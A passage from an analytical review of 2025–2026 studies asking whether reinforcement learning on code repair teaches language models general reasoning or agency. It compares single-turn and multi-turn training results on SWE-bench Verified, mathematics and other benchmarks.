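If coding RL is reasoning training, it should improve performance on non-interactive problems, such as mathematics or science exam questions answered without tools. If it is agency training, it should improve performance on interactive tasks outside coding, such as web research or spreadsheet work. Developers have claimed both kinds of gain. Wei and colleagues report improvement in mathematics after training only on bug fixes, and Zhipu AI reports that training on web search and software tasks improved general tool use.

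If a model trained on coding improves at neither reasoning tasks such as algebra nor agentic tasks such as web research, the training taught programming and little else, a possibility that the debate over the two labels tends to leave out. If it improves at only one, the result supports the matching label. If it improves at both, the result is harder to interpret because the skills overlap. A better reasoner chooses better searches, so better reasoning alone could explain a gain in web research. And a model that has learned to check its work by running tests might also check its algebra more carefully.

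A developer could reduce this ambiguity by training one copy of a model on single-turn versions of the tasks and another on multi-turn versions, with similar amounts of computing. If both copies improved equally at web research, the replies during training would not explain the gain. If the multi-turn copy improved more, something in the interaction would probably explain the difference, though it might just be learning to format commands. Badly formatted commands were the main problem for Golubev and colleagues' model before any training, when it solved only about 11% of SWE-bench Verified.

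Result tests also have a practical drawback: a developer can run them only after paying for training, so they can't be the only basis for choosing which tasks to include. The results may also vary with the model. The same repository tasks might teach a weak model to use a shell and a strong one to plan, so a result from a small open model may not hold for the largest models.

### What counts as agency

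The choice among these tests depends partly on what agency means. A common textbook definition in AI counts as an agent anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. This definition favors the tests about replies and lasting state, but it is so broad that it includes a thermostat and, arguably, a model that reads a puzzle and prints a solution.

Zhang and colleagues set a higher bar. Their definition has two parts, and a method can meet one without meeting the other. The formal part, which concerns the number of steps and the kind of environment, again supports the tests of replies and lasting state. The other part lists abilities that training should build, including self-reflection, and supports tests of the result. SWE-RL fails the formal part, but Wei and colleagues report that their model learned to question its first assumptions about a bug, which is a form of self-reflection.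 Someone who goes by the list of abilities could therefore call the method agentic.

An influential philosophical tradition associated with Donald Davidson ties agency to intentional action, which means doing something for a reason. Under this definition, agency depends largely on who chooses the next step. The definition doesn't clearly exclude silent reasoning, since a person working through a proof acts intentionally at each line. It is also hard to apply to language models, because philosophers disagree about whether these models have reasons or only behave as if they did.

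Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, avoid a single definition. Chai is a computer scientist and Railton a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan. They describe agency as a set of capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

- representing its environment, its own state and the actions open to it;
- having goals and directing its resources towards them;
- estimating the value of possible actions;
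- choosing and starting an action;
- planning over time and monitoring its own progress;
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened;
- doing all this more or less independently of outside control.

Their example of a system with a low profile is a sponge larva, which can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef, but can't plan. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a model is an agent, or whether its training is agency training, without asking in which respects.

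The four training tests correspond roughly to items on this list. Replies from the environment let the model learn from surprises. The model practices choice and independence when it decides the next step, and a late reward calls for planning. A lasting state makes self-monitoring more important because mistakes persist. Single-turn training on kernS would probably exercise planning and self-monitoring within the chain of thought, but the model could not compare an expectation with an outcome during the attempt and would get almost no practice in working independently.

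Chai and Railton also treat logical reasoning as a further capacity of more sophisticated agents, and they call reasoning and planning fundamental to such agents. If they are right, reasoning and agency are not alternatives, since better reasoning helps make a system a more capable agent. The question for coding RL is then which capacities a given exercise strengthens, and how much. Even a multi-hour build does not strengthen all of them because, as Chai and Railton observe, people still set coding agents' goals, and the agents are mainly free to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

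Chai and Railton also distinguish early chatbots, which react to prompts, from the agents that now interest researchers, which take the initiative. Asked to buy a cinema ticket, such an agent might check the schedules and reviews and consider the user's tastes without being told to. This independence reduces human oversight, which Chai and Railton identify as a distinctive source of risk. OpenAI's category "Model Autonomy" reflects a similar concern. For a developer who shares it, the most relevant measure is how many consecutive unchecked decisions the training rewards a model for making. A single-turn patch involves none outside the model's own thinking, while a repository task can involve a hundred.

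## What does single-turn training on code repair teach?

A model that writes one repair and stops gets no practice in choosing its next step. If that training still makes it a better agent, then reasoning training builds agency, and removing the terminal from the kernS task would hold back the model's agency less than a developer might expect. The two most directly relevant studies are from 2025. Wei and colleagues trained a model on past bug fixes and measured how its performance changed on mathematics and other tasks done without tools. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-Dev model on single-turn repair and then tested how easily it could become an agent.

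### Rewarding resemblance

Wei and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and records of public GitHub activity from 2015 to August 2024. They copied 4.6 million repositories, kept about 11 million accepted code changes after filtering, and from these picked changes that fixed a reported bug. Each prompt included the files the programmers had changed. It also included some related files they hadn't changed, because in earlier experiments the model had learned to edit every file in the prompt.

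An answer in the wrong format earned a reward of −1. Any other answer earned a score between 0 and 1 from a standard Python function for comparing sequences:

similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both patches

Suppose the accepted repair of kernS and the model's repair are both 200 characters long. If the model's repair differs by one character, it scores 0.995, even if that character makes the function crash. A working repair that takes a different approach and shares only 80 characters with the accepted one scores 0.4. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring solutions that work equally well. They also tried giving 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, but the average reward was still about zero when training ended because real repairs vary too much for exact matches to be common.

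NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) later compared this kind of reward, based on text similarity, with one from a language model that judged whether the model's repair meant the same thing as the reference repair. Training on single-turn repair improved the model with either reward, but the judge worked better. Text similarity was unreliable below 0.5, where a repair might be wrong or merely different. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends running the tests whenever a project has them and using similarity only as a supplement.

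Training ran for 1,600 updates, each using 16 attempts at every one of 32 bugs, or about 819,000 attempts in all. The trained model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which Wei and colleagues call the best published result at the time for a model with under 100 billion parameters.

To score 41.0%, the model named the files that seemed relevant to each bug, wrote 500 candidate repairs per bug, and wrote tests meant to reproduce the problem. A fixed pipeline ran the candidates against the project's existing tests and up to 30 of the new ones, and submitted the candidate that did best. With 20 candidates instead of 500, the score was 33.6%. So some of the 41.0% comes from searching through many guesses, and the evaluation involved running code, which training did not.

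### How much was formatting?

Wei and colleagues isolated the repair step by giving the models the right files and taking a single answer for each bug. Llama 3.3 solved 5.4% of the bugs before training and 34.8% afterwards. Some of this gain probably came from formatting, because the share of Llama's answers in a format the pipeline could use rose from 12.2% to 95.6%.

The untrained model gave usable answers for 61 bugs, and 27 were right. The trained model gave usable answers for 478, and 174 were right. The success rate per usable answer therefore fell from 44% to 36%. The untrained model probably managed the format mostly on easier bugs, so this drop doesn't mean that training made the model worse at repair. But a large part of the gain could come from learning to write an edit correctly.

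A fairer comparison is with a Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked repairs, mixed with general coding and conversation data. That model got the format right 96.2% of the time and solved 29.6% of the bugs. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 5.2 percentage points more, or 26 more bugs, with slightly worse formatting. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning taught something about repair beyond formatting, although the two models also differed in their training data.

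They then gave all three models five kinds of task that the reinforcement learning had not included:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Llama 3.3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Write short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, first version | Write code that uses libraries | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, second version | The same | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
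| CRUXEval, input | Work out what input gives a stated output | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, output | Work out what a short program returns | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict format | Solve mathematics problems | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient format | The same | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU | Answer general knowledge questions | 86.49 | 85.26 | 86.82 |

Most people cite the mathematics result, because algebra has so little to do with fixing software. The gain is 10.5 points under the strict rule, which accepts an answer only in the form specified in the prompt. When Wei and colleagues also accepted answers in a box, a common way of marking a final answer, the untrained model's score rose to 70.9 and the gain shrank to 2.8 points. The trained model's score was the same under both rules. About three-quarters of the 10.5-point gain therefore came from following the required format,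 as one would expect from a reward that gives −1 for every badly formatted answer.

Following a format is a useful skill, and agents need it too, but it isn't what people usually mean by reasoning.

The score on the library benchmark did not change in either version. Wei and colleagues list library use among the tasks that improved, but it improved only relative to the supervised model, which got worse. The 3.7-point gain on HumanEval+ amounts to six more problems solved out of 164.

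The largest gains that hold up under scrutiny are on CRUXEval, which requires careful step-by-step thinking about code. The trained model improved by 11.1 points at predicting inputs and 13.6 at predicting outputs. Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly the same gain on outputs (13.2 points), so reinforcement learning probably added little there, but it beat supervised fine-tuning by 3.2 points on inputs. Wei and colleagues also print excerpts in which the trained model questions its first guess, weighs alternatives, and breaks a problem into parts, including on mathematics. The excerpts show that the model can do these things, but not how often it does them or how often Llama did them before training.

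I read SWE-RL as good evidence that the training improves repair and weaker evidence that it improves general reasoning. It provides no evidence about agency, because Wei and colleagues never ran the model as an agent. They acknowledge this limitation, writing that the pipeline's fixed stages keep the model from learning through feedback.

### From single answers to an agent

Moonshot AI went further and turned its single-turn model, Kimi-Dev, into an agent. It had built Kimi-Dev from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, in three stages. The first was mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and final tuning, on about 150 billion tokens drawn mainly from GitHub bug reports and code changes. In the second, the model was trained to imitate worked examples by DeepSeek's R1, which showed long chains of thought leading to a repair or a test. The third was single-turn reinforcement learning on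 fixing bugs and writing tests.

The third stage started with problems that the model could solve at least once in 16 tries and added harder ones as it improved. The success rate and answer length rose steadily during this training, and the longer answers contained more analysis and self-correction. In a fixed pipeline, Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one repair and one test per bug, and 60.4% when it chose among 40 repairs using 40 tests.

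Moonshot AI then had the model imitate 5,016 recorded agent attempts from a public collection called SWE-smith. The resulting agent solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per bug, in a harness that allowed up to 100 turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49.0% in the same kind of harness.

*Kimi-Dev* compares four starting points to find out which stage helped. Each was trained to imitate the same sets of agent attempts, which ranged in size from zero to the full 5,016.

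| Starting point | With few agent examples | Where extra turns stopped helping much |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Qwen model | Needed all 5,016 examples to reach its best score | About 50 turns |
| After mid-training | Behind the next two at first, level with them from 200 examples | About 60 turns |
| After imitating R1's reasoning | Best of the four with no examples, but fell sharply at 200 | About 70 turns |
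| After reinforcement learning | Best in nearly all the other cases | Still improving past 70 turns |

The raw model needed 5,016 example agent attempts, or about 403 million tokens (1.5 × 2²⁸), to reach its best score. The model with reinforcement learning matched that score after 100 examples, or about 8.4 million tokens (2²³), which is 48 times fewer tokens.

The saving is only in agent examples. The earlier mid-training used about 370 times as many tokens as the full set of agent attempts. It may still be worthwhile, because old code changes are plentiful and recorded agent attempts take a lot of resources to produce. When scores rise slowly with more data, a moderate difference in ability can also look like a huge saving in examples. With all 5,016 examples, the two models were about ten points apart.

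### Better first repairs or better recovery?

The results on turn limits are the best evidence that reasoning training had also taught something like persistence. Moonshot AI suggests that a model which has learned to reconsider its ideas within a long chain of thought also makes better use of many turns. The results for the four models fit this, since each further stage of training raised the number of turns at which returns began to diminish.

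A second measurement gives a more modest result. Moonshot AI had another language model label each turn of the agents' work, and used the labels to find the point where an agent had finished its first repair but not yet retested it. Over three runs of 500 bugs, submitting the code at that point would have solved 484 cases for the agent built from the raw model and 605 for the one with reinforcement learning. By the end of their attempts, the agents had solved another 94 and 113 cases, respectively.

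The final totals were therefore 578 and 718. Of the 140-case difference, 121 cases were already there at the first repair, and only 19 came from what the agents did after it. The earlier training mainly helped the agent get the repair right the first time more often. Recovery also improved a little, with the raw model's agent turning about 9% of its failed first repairs into successes and the other agent about 13%.

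This split only roughly matches the one between reasoning and agency. Making a first repair takes some agency, because the agent has to search the project and decide which files to read. The later gains also include the effect of writing tests, as *Kimi-Dev* acknowledges, so they don't measure reflection alone.

On one SymPy bug, an agent recovered from a wrong first repair by using a terminal to find what 40 single-turn attempts had missed. In version 1.7, SymPy's symbol objects gained an attribute they shouldn't have had, because one of their parent classes lacked a line. The user who reported the bug guessed that "some parent class" was responsible but didn't name it. In the single-turn pipeline, Kimi-Dev never picked the right file in 40 attempts, and usually chose the one that defines symbols. All four agents wrote a script to reproduce the problem, and all four got the first repair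 wrong. Only the agent trained with reinforcement learning then wrote another script to list every parent class, found the one with the missing line, and fixed it. Moonshot AI chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen.

### Did reasoning become agency?

The 48-fold comparison is limited evidence for that claim because single-turn practice wasn't the only difference between the two models. The mid-training text also contained records of simulated agents at work. To make them, Moonshot AI had a Qwen model explore real projects with tools for opening and searching files, but not for running code. Moonshot AI then rewrote the projects' real changes as an agent's steps, with the programmer's commit message as the thought and the edit as the action. It also inserted moments in which the agent opens a wrong file and realizes it needs no change, to strengthen self-reflection.

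These records came to about 10 billion tokens, and the model trained on them four times, so they made up roughly 40 billion of the 150 billion tokens, or 27%. Another 20 billion tokens kept the order in which programmers had made their changes, which Moonshot AI compares to an agent's alternation of thought and action. All three trained starting points had been trained on this material, unlike the raw model, and Moonshot AI did not train a version without it.

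Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent attempts that all four models imitated, and each one demonstrates how to search, reproduce a bug, edit and retest. The harness's instructions also suggest this sequence. Claude's examples explain where much of the agents' routine came from, but not the differences between the models, since all four imitated the same attempts. Without any examples, the model trained with reinforcement learning did worse as an agent than the version from just before that stage, and Moonshot AI suspects that it had adapted too closely to the single-turn format. Single-turn reinforcement learning seems to have made the model quicker to learn agent work from a demonstration, but these results don't show that it produced an agent.

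The last two starting points best isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they shared the same mid-training and reasoning examples. *Kimi-Dev* describes their scores as mostly similar, except when they were trained on no agent attempts or on 200. The model with only mid-training also caught up after 200 attempts. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which describes a rival training method, estimates from Moonshot AI's published graph that the mid-trained model reached about 46.0% with the full set of agent attempts, and reports 38.0% for the raw model in its own tests. If those figures are comparable, mid-training accounts for about 8 of the 10.6 points between the raw model and Kimi-Dev, and the reasoning examples and reinforcement learning together account for the other 2.6.

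A model can learn a lot about code repair from code changes without any reinforcement learning. In a side experiment, Wei and colleagues trained a much smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of code changes and gave it some supervised fine-tuning. It solved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified in their pipeline.

### Which part of the text mattered?

NVIDIA has since run something close to the control that Moonshot AI left out. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) mid-trained copies of a Nemotron model on two versions of a 100-billion-token dataset. One version contained only natural material, such as whole repositories, code changes and system logs. In the other, recorded agent attempts replaced about a tenth of that material. Both models and a copy without mid-training then went through the same supervised fine-tuning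 on agent work.

The copy without mid-training scored 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified, the model mid-trained on natural material alone scored 60.5%, and the model also mid-trained on agent attempts scored 63.5%. The agent attempts produced most of the gain, even though they were a small share of the text. This makes it more likely that the simulated agents in Kimi-Dev's mid-training contributed to its head start. The two cases differ, however, because NVIDIA's attempts came from working harnesses in which agents could run commands and tests, and its models already scored much higher than Qwen2.5 before any mid-training.

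*daVinci-Dev*, however, shows that a model can get a large head start without agent transcripts in mid-training. It used the same raw Qwen model and the same 5,016 agent attempts as Moonshot AI. For mid-training, it turned code changes into documents that present the bug report, the relevant files, a summary and then the edits in order, with no tool calls. The score rose from 38.0% to 46.4%, about as much as after Moonshot AI's mid-training, with fewer than half the tokens. But the documents deliberately follow the order in which an agent works, finding and reading files before editing them.

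### When the agent examples improve

The daVinci-Dev team also retested the finished Kimi-Dev model that Moonshot AI had released. Instead of the 5,016 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the team used about 18,500 successful attempts by GLM-4.6, a later model from Zhipu AI, on tasks built from real code changes.

| Starting point | With Claude's 5,016 attempts | With GLM-4.6's 18,500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
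| Raw Qwen model | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Kimi-Dev | 48.6% | 56.2% |
| daVinci-Dev's mid-training on code changes | 46.4% | 58.2% |

With the better examples, Kimi-Dev's lead of more than ten points disappeared. The change of examples alone raised the raw model's score by 18.6 points, more than any of the earlier training had. The team had an interest in this result because it wanted to beat Kimi-Dev, but its own method's advantage also shrank, from 8.4 points to 1.6. The Kimi-Dev score in the first column is Moonshot AI's own figure, while the others come from the retest.

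Moonshot AI had seen a milder version of the same pattern. On two other benchmarks, one with more recent bugs and one with nine programming languages other than Python, the models with reasoning training did clearly better when agent examples were scarce. The raw and mid-trained models narrowed the gap as the number of examples grew. Single-turn skill seems to substitute for good demonstrations when a developer has few of them, and to matter much less when it has many. None of these experiments then trained the agents with multi-turn reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether the early advantage would have helped there.

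A smaller result suggests that single-turn practice still helps a little when there is already plenty of agent data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning on agent attempts alone with fine-tuning on a mixture that also includes single-turn exercises in finding bugs, repairing them and writing tests. On SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 was 49.9% with the mixture and 48.9% without it, and pass@4 was 65.2% and 62.8%. The pass@1 gain is five bugs, which could easily be chance, and NVIDIA calls the comparison preliminary. NVIDIA still used the mixture for the final model, with 389,000 single-turn examples and 125,000 agent examples. It had the model think at length on the single-turn exercises but not on the agent ones.

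## What does multi-turn interaction add to the training?

Researchers have studied what interaction adds by training models in environments that respond to their actions and comparing them with the untrained versions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* Using small models and short tasks allowed them to examine individual steps as well as final scores.

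### More attempts or more turns

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to Pass@(K,T), the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each may take at most T turns. Raising K gives the model more fresh starts, while raising T gives it more room to build on what it has already found. In the paper's example, a model is asked the nationality of a film's director. If it doesn't know the director, it must search for the name and then for the nationality, so a hundred attempts with one search each won't help.

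Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task. In the one closest to software work, the model submits a complete program for a programming puzzle, sees which unit tests it fails, and revises it, for up to 10 turns. The others were a grid game called FrozenLake (70 turns), tool-calling tasks (24 turns) and database queries (10 turns). Some of their analyses also used Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs, with 50 turns.

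The trained models continued to outperform the untrained ones as the number of attempts rose to 128. In earlier studies of single-turn mathematics, the untrained model caught up when both got enough attempts, which suggests that training only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. With multi-turn interaction, training seems to let models solve some problems they couldn't solve before.

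Zhai and colleagues found the same effect in a search agent, but it was small. On 100 questions that required linked searches, the trained model solved five that the untrained version had failed in all 64 attempts, and lost the ability to solve one other. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three. The net gain of four on the search questions is therefore not much larger than random variation.

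### A lead that depends on the turn budget

Zhu and colleagues then fixed the number of attempts at eight and varied the turn budget. The prompt always included the number of turns left. The table shows the percentage of programming puzzles solved. "Full-budget training" always allowed all 10 turns, while "mixed-budget training", their proposed remedy, varied the limit from task to task.

| Model | Training | 25% of the turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
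|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | None | 34.0 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| 4 billion parameters | Full-budget | 29.2 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| 4 billion parameters | Mixed-budget | 38.1 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | None | 42.8 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | Full-budget | 31.5 | 54.5 | 60.8 | 66.5 |
| 8 billion parameters | Mixed-budget | 45.5 | 59.8 | 64.6 | 66.8 |

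Full-budget training added about 10 points to either model with all 10 turns, but it made both models worse with a quarter of the turns, and the larger one lost more than 11 points. The other three tasks followed much the same pattern. Across the four tasks and two model sizes, the models trained with GRPO led in every comparison with at least half the turns. With a quarter, they trailed in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other.

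A tight budget makes some tasks impossible, which could produce a similar pattern, so Zhu and colleagues calculated the best possible score at each budget. A shorter budget lowers that score on FrozenLake and the tool-calling tasks. But on the programming puzzles and database queries, the model can submit a full answer on its first turn, so the best possible score is always 100%. The trained model's poor performance there comes from how it uses its early turns.

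### Are the individual steps any better?

To find out, Zhu and colleagues compared single steps by the 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. They collected moments from the middle of attempts, half from each version, and had each version write 16 possible next steps from the same history. They then compared the average quality of the steps. On the programming puzzles, a step's quality was the share of unit tests that the submitted program passed. On FrozenLake, they could calculate exactly how good each move was.

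The trained model's next step was better than the untrained model's in only 46.8% of cases on the programming puzzles and 42.8% on FrozenLake. The average quality of its steps was no higher, and slightly lower in places. Training improved the results of whole attempts but not the typical step.

A program that passes fewer tests can still be a useful step. With nine turns left, a model might submit a rough version to find out which tests fail, and this measure would count that against the model. However, the FrozenLake calculation includes what each move makes possible later and gave a similar result, so such probing is probably not the whole explanation.

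The trained model did better than the untrained one after mistakes. For the programming puzzles, Zhu and colleagues had a smaller Qwen model alter the code at a random point in an attempt, and kept the cases where the altered program passed fewer tests. The trained model wrote the better next step in 67.3% of these cases. When both models continued from the altered code to the end, the trained one solved 38.5% of the puzzles and the untrained one 22.9%. On FrozenLake, the trained model made the better move after an error in 65.7% of cases, and reached the goal 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model.

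Zhu and colleagues rightly caution that these constructed errors are proxies. An attempt at a programming puzzle presumably continues only while some test is failing, so most of the ordinary cases after the first turn also follow a failed program. The constructed cases differ because they suddenly damage code that had been doing better. A smaller check used the models' own errors. From 191 points where a tool call had just failed, the trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

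The trained model's steps also compared better late in an attempt than early on. This may be partly the same finding, since a model still working near its turn limit has usually had something go wrong.

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, had earlier trained Llama models in a similar way at Meta. The model attempted a contest programming problem up to three times, and after each failure it saw the results of a few public tests. A separate, hidden set of tests determined the reward. They compared three linked attempts with three independent ones, so that both methods had the same number of tries:

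| Model | Linked attempts, before and after training | Independent attempts, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% → 16.0% | 11.8% → 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 27.4% → 40.1% | 26.2% → 30.3% |

Before training, the replies barely helped either model. After training, both models used them well, but the smaller one became worse at solving problems without them, much as Zhu and colleagues' models did on short budgets. The larger model improved both with and without the replies, so small model size may partly explain the loss. However, in Zhu and colleagues' study, the 8-billion-parameter model lost more on a short budget than the 4-billion-parameter one.

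Gehring and colleagues also checked whether their models used the test results or just benefited from another try. When they replaced the real results with those from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem, the models became much worse at repairing their programs. The training had therefore taught the models to use the test results.

### How whole attempts improve when steps do not

Zhu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the probabilities that the two versions of the model assign to the same text. They began with how surprising the trained model's actions are to the untrained model:

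surprise of an action = −(sum, over its tokens, of the log of each token's probability under the untrained model)

On Terminal-Bench, the average negative log-probability under the untrained model was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the untrained model's own. The two ranges largely overlapped, so the trained model was mostly choosing actions that the untrained model might also have chosen. The difference of 1.95 means that the untrained model was about seven times less likely to produce a typical trained action than a typical action of its own. That gap is modest for one action, but it multiplies over an attempt, so ten such actions in a row would be about 300 million times less probable.

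They then compared whole attempts:

ratio for an attempt = sum, over its turns, of (log probability under the trained model − log probability under the untrained model)

The log ratio reached about 228 for the trained model's successful attempts, meaning that the trained model was about 10⁹⁹ times more likely than the untrained one to write exactly that text. For the untrained model's successful attempts, it was about 26. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes a model more reliable at combining individually ordinary steps. An untrained model might choose any one of these steps but would almost never produce the whole sequence, even in 128 attempts.

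The explanation is plausible, but the numbers support it only loosely. Text written by one model is, on average, more probable under that model than under any other. The ratio accumulates over tokens, so two models that differ only in style would also produce a large total on a long attempt. Zhu and colleagues compared attempts of similar length and still found a gap of about 186, so length alone doesn't explain the gap, but style still might.

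The surprise figures also count only the actions, while the ratio counts both the actions and the thinking between them. Some of the shift could therefore be in how the model reasons about the output it has just read. Whether this is so is the most important thing to find out when trying to separate reasoning training from agency training.

### Training with varied turn budgets

Zhu and colleagues also tracked both kinds of score during training. On the programming puzzles, the reward for the whole task rose by 0.331 over the run, while the average quality of a single step fell by 0.097. Step quality fell gradually, so the drop wasn't specific to the final version of the model. However, they measured step quality on 512 fixed moments from the untrained model's attempts, which may have become less typical of the situations the trained model encountered.

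One simple explanation is the reward. Under full-budget training, a program that passes on the tenth turn earns as much as one that passes on the first, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to be careful early. Mixed-budget training, which Zhu and colleagues call BudgetMix RL, changes this incentive. For each task, the developer picks a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full budget and tells the model what it is. An attempt that runs out of turns earns zero.

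Averaged over the four tasks, two model sizes and three training algorithms, this method beat full-budget training by 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 points with half, 4.0 points with three-quarters and about one point with all of them. Step quality on the programming puzzles held steady or rose slightly during training, and the larger model no longer got worse on tight budgets. Much of the dependence on a long budget was therefore learned behavior that the reward had encouraged.

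Another possible remedy is to score every step. On FrozenLake, where the value of a move can be calculated, rewarding good moves directly largely removed the weakness on short budgets. Step values can't be calculated this way on the tool-calling tasks, and neither algorithms that estimate them nor scores from a strong language model gave a consistent improvement.

The direct evidence on step quality comes from one 4-billion-parameter model. The tasks were short puzzles, tool calls, database queries and a terminal benchmark, none of which requires finding a fault in a large project. Every step on the programming puzzles is a complete answer, but an agent working on kernS spends much of its time searching and reading, and no test can score those steps. The finding that training improved recovery more than ordinary steps may hold for repositories, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that.

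### Training on repositories

Two projects from 2025 show that multi-turn training works on real repositories. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes DeepSWE-Preview, a coding agent the company built with a research team called Agentica. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open model that already wrote long chains of thought, and trained it on 4,500 repository tasks using only reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. They removed tasks from projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified, so the agent did not practice on SymPy, the library that contains kernS.

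Over 200 updates, the agent's pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. Its pass@16 was 71%, and a system for choosing among 16 attempts reached 59%. The final agent often wrote scripts to test unusual inputs and looked for existing tests that its repair might break. Together AI gives selected examples of this behavior but doesn't count how often it occurred before and after training.

Golubev and colleagues started from a larger but older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which wrote brief reasoning before each command. They trained it in stages and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified and on two sets of newer bugs they had kept out of training.

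| Version of the model | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@10 | Bugs from May, pass@1 | Bugs from June, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After imitating its own successful attempts | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After reinforcement learning with up to 40 turns | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After reinforcement learning with up to 80 turns | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

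The first gain came from practice with the command format. The model attempted each task 10 times, and Golubev and colleagues trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts that passed, leaving out any step with a badly formatted command. Reinforcement learning then added 18.5 points. The trained model's single attempts did better than the untrained model's best of 10, although the untrained model's formatting errors exaggerate that gain. Reinforcement learning still raised pass@10 by 15.4 points over the version that had already learned the format, so it made the model more reliable and also able to fix more bugs.

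In one stage, Golubev and colleagues doubled the turn limit, doubled the length of text the model could read, and dropped the easiest and the never-solved problems. The score rose by 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and hardly changed on the newer bugs. Because the three changes came together, the result is hard to interpret as a test of Zhu and colleagues' finding.

The average attempt became longer in this last stage, but this may mostly reflect a smaller penalty for long attempts rather than learned persistence. Golubev and colleagues' penalty began at 10 steps in both stages and reached 1 at the turn limit, which was higher in the second. A successful attempt of 40 steps therefore received a reward of 0 in the first stage and about 0.57 in the second. Other developers' agents have become quicker with training, so attempt length is a poor sign of agency.

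Wang and Ammanabrolu provide the most direct evidence that turn budgets matter on repositories. Their trained model scored 3% with a limit of 10 tool calls, 18% with 25, and 22% with 40. However, they tested on only 25 tasks and allowed longer responses along with the extra calls. The kind of reward mattered just as much. With the largest budget, the model reached 22% when they rewarded it for the share of tests passed, but only about 4% when they rewarded only complete success, because it almost never earned a reward.

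Mixed-budget training might run into the same problem on repositories, because with the smallest budgets the model would often run out of turns before finding the fault.

### What can a model that already reasons show?

DeepSWE-Preview gained 19 points without any further single-turn exercises, but its starting model had already learned to reason at length, so the gain may not all come from agency training. The experiment shows how much interaction adds to a reasoning model, but not whether it would have added as much without the reasoning.

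Together AI ran something close to that experiment. When it trained the same Qwen model with long thinking switched off, performance improved only a little. If this result is sound, the multi-turn training depended on reasoning the model could already do. But Together AI gives no figures and suggests that the model may have been too small to manage without long thinking.

Golubev and colleagues' result suggests otherwise, since their model gained 18.5 points without a long chain of thought. But it had more than twice as many parameters, and they used a different harness, reward and set of tasks. Long thinking therefore isn't necessary for multi-turn training to work, but it may let a smaller model benefit.

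DeepSWE-Preview's thinking also changed during training. Its attempts came to have more steps but less text overall, so the thinking per step fell sharply. The agent often used about 2,000 tokens to work out the cause of a bug and only 100 or 200 to scroll through a file. This could be called agency training, because the model learned to act more and think less, or reasoning training, because it learned when to think. Together AI attributes part of the change to its decision to leave attempts that hit the length, time or step limits out of the updates.

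Neither project trained a matching copy of its model on single-turn versions of the same tasks, so the gains could also come from practice with the harness or from much more training on Python bugs.

### Is error recovery a separate skill?

In these experiments, error recovery is the ability most often attributed to interaction. If it is a skill separate from reasoning, single-turn training should have little effect on it. If it is ordinary reasoning applied to new evidence, models that reason better should also recover better, whether or not they have practiced with a terminal.

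The case for treating revision as a separate skill from solving is that training can improve one while making the other worse. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained with single-turn reinforcement learning became "effective solvers but poor revisers". When one such model got a question wrong five turns in a row, it repeated the same wrong answer in nearly 70% of cases. The untrained model changed its answer more often. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, and in Gehring and colleagues' smaller model, recovery from errors improved while unaided answers got slightly worse.

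However, recovering from an error takes a good deal of reasoning. When a test of kernS fails, the error message gives only the symptom, and the model has to work out the cause. Zhai and colleagues found that training changed how their search agent used the information it retrieved more than it changed what the agent searched for. That looks more like better reasoning about evidence than a new way of acting. Kimi-Dev, which had trained only on single-turn repairs, also benefited more from extra turns once it had learned to work as an agent.

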